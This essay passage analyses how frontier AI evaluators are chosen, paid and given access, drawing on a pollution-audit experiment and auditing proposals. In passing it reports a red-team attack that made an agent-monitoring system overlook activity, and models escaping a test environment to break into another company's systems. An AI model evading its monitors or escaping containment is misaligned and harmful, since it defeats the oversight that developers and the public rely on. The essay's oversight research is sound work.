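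So this review could show that an argument had flaws, but not whether the model was dangerous. It was possible only because DeepMind had published its reasoning in unusual detail, and Barrett and colleagues worry that public criticism will discourage developers from publishing that much again. A company that publishes two vague paragraphs gives reviewers much less to criticize. A regulator could remove the advantage of being vague by requiring a safety case in a fixed form.

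Government institutes have a different mix of powers. CAISI designs its own tests and doesn't need developers' money, but developers decide how much access it gets. The European AI Office can demand access but may still need help with testing. METR says on its website that it provides technical assistance to the AI Office and has a partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Shopping for an evaluator

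A developer that can choose its evaluator can game the system even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each pass 90% of safe models, but the strict one passes 10% of unsafe models, the middling one 30% and the lenient one 50%. They might differ because some are better at drawing out a model's abilities. Before the evaluation, the probability that the model is safe is 0.6, and the regulator requires at least 0.8.

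| How the model gets its evaluator | Models approved per 100 | Unsafe models approved | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot, and the regulator treats all passes alike | 66 | 12 | 6 |
| By lot, and the regulator knows how strict each evaluator is | 41 | 5 | 15 |
| The developer chooses, and the regulator treats all passes alike | 74 | 20 | −26 |
| The developer chooses, and the regulator knows how strict each one is | 66 | 12 | 6 |
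| The developer tries one after another in secret until it gets a pass | 87 | 27 | −50 |

If the regulator treats all passes alike, developers choose the lenient evaluator. The strict one loses its customers and must close or become more lenient. The probability of safety after a pass from the lenient evaluator is only 0.73, so a regulator that knew how strict each evaluator was would reject that pass. Developers would then go to the middling evaluator, the most lenient one whose pass still wins approval. Publishing evaluators' records would therefore help, but also assigning evaluators to developers by lot would help more.

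In the last row, the developer can also end a contract without disclosing it, so a developer that fails with one evaluator tries the next. The figures assume that the evaluators make independent errors. This overstates the damage, because three teams examining the same model would miss some of the same problems. A register of every engagement, including those that end early, would stop developers from switching evaluators unnoticed, because the regulator would know that two earlier evaluators had started work and reported nothing.

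### Paying auditors from a common pool

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat can help show whether changing who chooses and pays the auditor makes much difference in practice. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private environmental auditor and submit the auditor's report each year. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen subset, about half, of 473 factories.

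For those factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Soon afterwards, other technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited responded by cutting pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

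The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the common pool from that of the rechecks. It does show that the old auditors' problem was mostly their incentives, since they measured pollution properly once they had a financial reason to.

The scheme would be harder to apply to AI. A technician can repeat a measurement at a chimney in a day and compare two numbers. To recheck an AI evaluation, a second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and similar skill, and might get a different result even if both teams were honest. Random assignment also works better with dozens of interchangeable auditors than with a handful of specialised groups. But a regulator could pay evaluators from a levy on developers without waiting for a large market to form, and it could have a second team repeat a few of the most important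 tests.

### Why rewarding auditors only for catches fails

Bova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying an evaluator for each violation it finds can destroy the market for good auditing. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy the most profitable strategies. An auditor can invest in good methods, at a net loss of 1 unit, or do a cheap job that catches nobody. The companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to develop AI safely, but the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

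Suppose the government pays auditors 2 units for each unsafe company they catch. A company facing a good auditor behaves safely, so the good auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it invested. A bad auditor also catches nobody, but it invested nothing and breaks even. Because the scheme doesn't pay auditors for preventing violations, they stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

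A flat payment of 2 units to every auditor doesn't help, because a bad auditor would keep all of it and a good one would keep only 1 after the cost of its work. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor except those found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A good auditor then earns 1 unit, while a bad one earns 2 if its failure isn't discovered and nothing if it is, so good work pays better on average if the chance of discovery is more than half. With a payment of 10 units, a chance of just over one in ten would be enough.

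The government therefore needs a way to discover what auditors have missed, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. For common failures, such as bad medical advice, it would learn from experience after release which evaluators had been careless. But if an evaluator missed a model's ability to help with biological weapons, the government might not find out until a disaster years later, when withholding the evaluator's fee would do little to make up for the harm.

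Bova and colleagues also find that the benefit of paying auditors shrinks when there are only about ten AI companies instead of 50, and the most advanced part of the industry is even more concentrated. They warn that strong auditing slows companies down for little gain when the risks are low. Their auditors check whether a company is developing AI safely, which may be easier to observe than whether a finished model is safe.

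### Evaluators inside the company

Two proposals from 2026 would give evaluators much more access than most have now. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent evaluators work in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as its safety staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised them ongoing access.

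A trial at Anthropic in March 2026 shows what an outside evaluator with inside access could add. A METR employee spent three weeks there attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for misconduct. By changing one setting, the employee could make the software misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to examine it. METR said the flaw was far from obvious without knowledge of Anthropic's systems, and a tester using the model from outside would have been very unlikely to find it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the software would have caught the attack almost immediately if it had also been able to read the employee's notes. A current AI model would therefore find the attack much harder to repeat, because the software can read its reasoning.

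Working on a developer's premises doesn't guarantee an evaluator full access. In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face's systems. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The two groups returned to OpenAI for a three-week test of its monitoring, published in October, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

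The proposal by Charnock and colleagues handles the choice of tests and access well. Evaluators could follow up surprises, compare documents with what staff tell them, and examine versions of the model from the middle of training, which may show bad behaviour that the finished model no longer does. The developer should grant their requests unless it gives a specific reason to refuse. Evaluators could also see the logs of tests that the developer never reported, which would reduce selective disclosure more than any amount of testing from outside.

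Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board, and later perhaps to a government body. But Charnock and colleagues mention, as one way to reassure nervous developers, a clause that would let them withdraw before the findings are published. Developers could then leave silently again, and would regain most of their freedom to select evidence.

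Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators rotate between companies, declare conflicts of interest, and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its rivals. These rules would limit the influence of friendships and career ambitions, but they don't settle who pays the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues compare their scheme to the inspectors who work permanently at American nuclear plants and large banks. Those inspectors work for the government, and the plant or bank can't make them leave. An evaluator invited by the developer is in a weaker position, and if the developer decides when reviews happen, they will tend to happen when it expects good results.

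In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a private auditing profession that works more like financial auditing. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of checking that the developer had met criteria it chose, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and a new body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

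They call for urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit, and an appendix covers alternatives to payment by the audited company. But none of their eight recommended next steps is a new way of paying auditors. Given the evidence from Gujarat, this looks like the most important gap in those steps. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell such audits, so they have a stake in the idea, though they also know the work better than most.

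Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A regulator therefore can't yet use an audit to rule out that a developer has hidden some of its tests.

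### Leaks, delay and scarce expertise

Evaluators need access to do useful work, but that access creates a security risk. Someone who steals an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers, but they will also see and overhear things outside their remit. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who has to wait before joining a rival may be less of a risk than an employee who can join one immediately.

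Developers also worry that a court could order them to hand over an evaluator's notes, as one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in may create evidence against itself, a risk that a rival can avoid by refusing them. A legal duty to host evaluators would remove that advantage.

Outside review also takes time. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on one round of comments on the DeepMind safety case, without access to the model. Three months is about three times the US government's maximum review period. A permanent team could work faster because it would already have contracts, passes and some knowledge of the company's systems, and it could do much of its work during training. But it would occupy staff on both sides all year, and evaluators who stay for years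 may come to see things as the company does. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the company review the evaluators' findings from time to time.

Qualified evaluators are probably harder to find than money. METR received funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. In the same year it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, assessed four developers, tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and investigated the Hugging Face incident. Rotation and random assignment both require several teams of similar ability, and an evaluator who works inside one developer cannot test the others. A regulator that wanted a second opinion on METR's work would have few other groups to ask, and its own advisers might well have come from METR.
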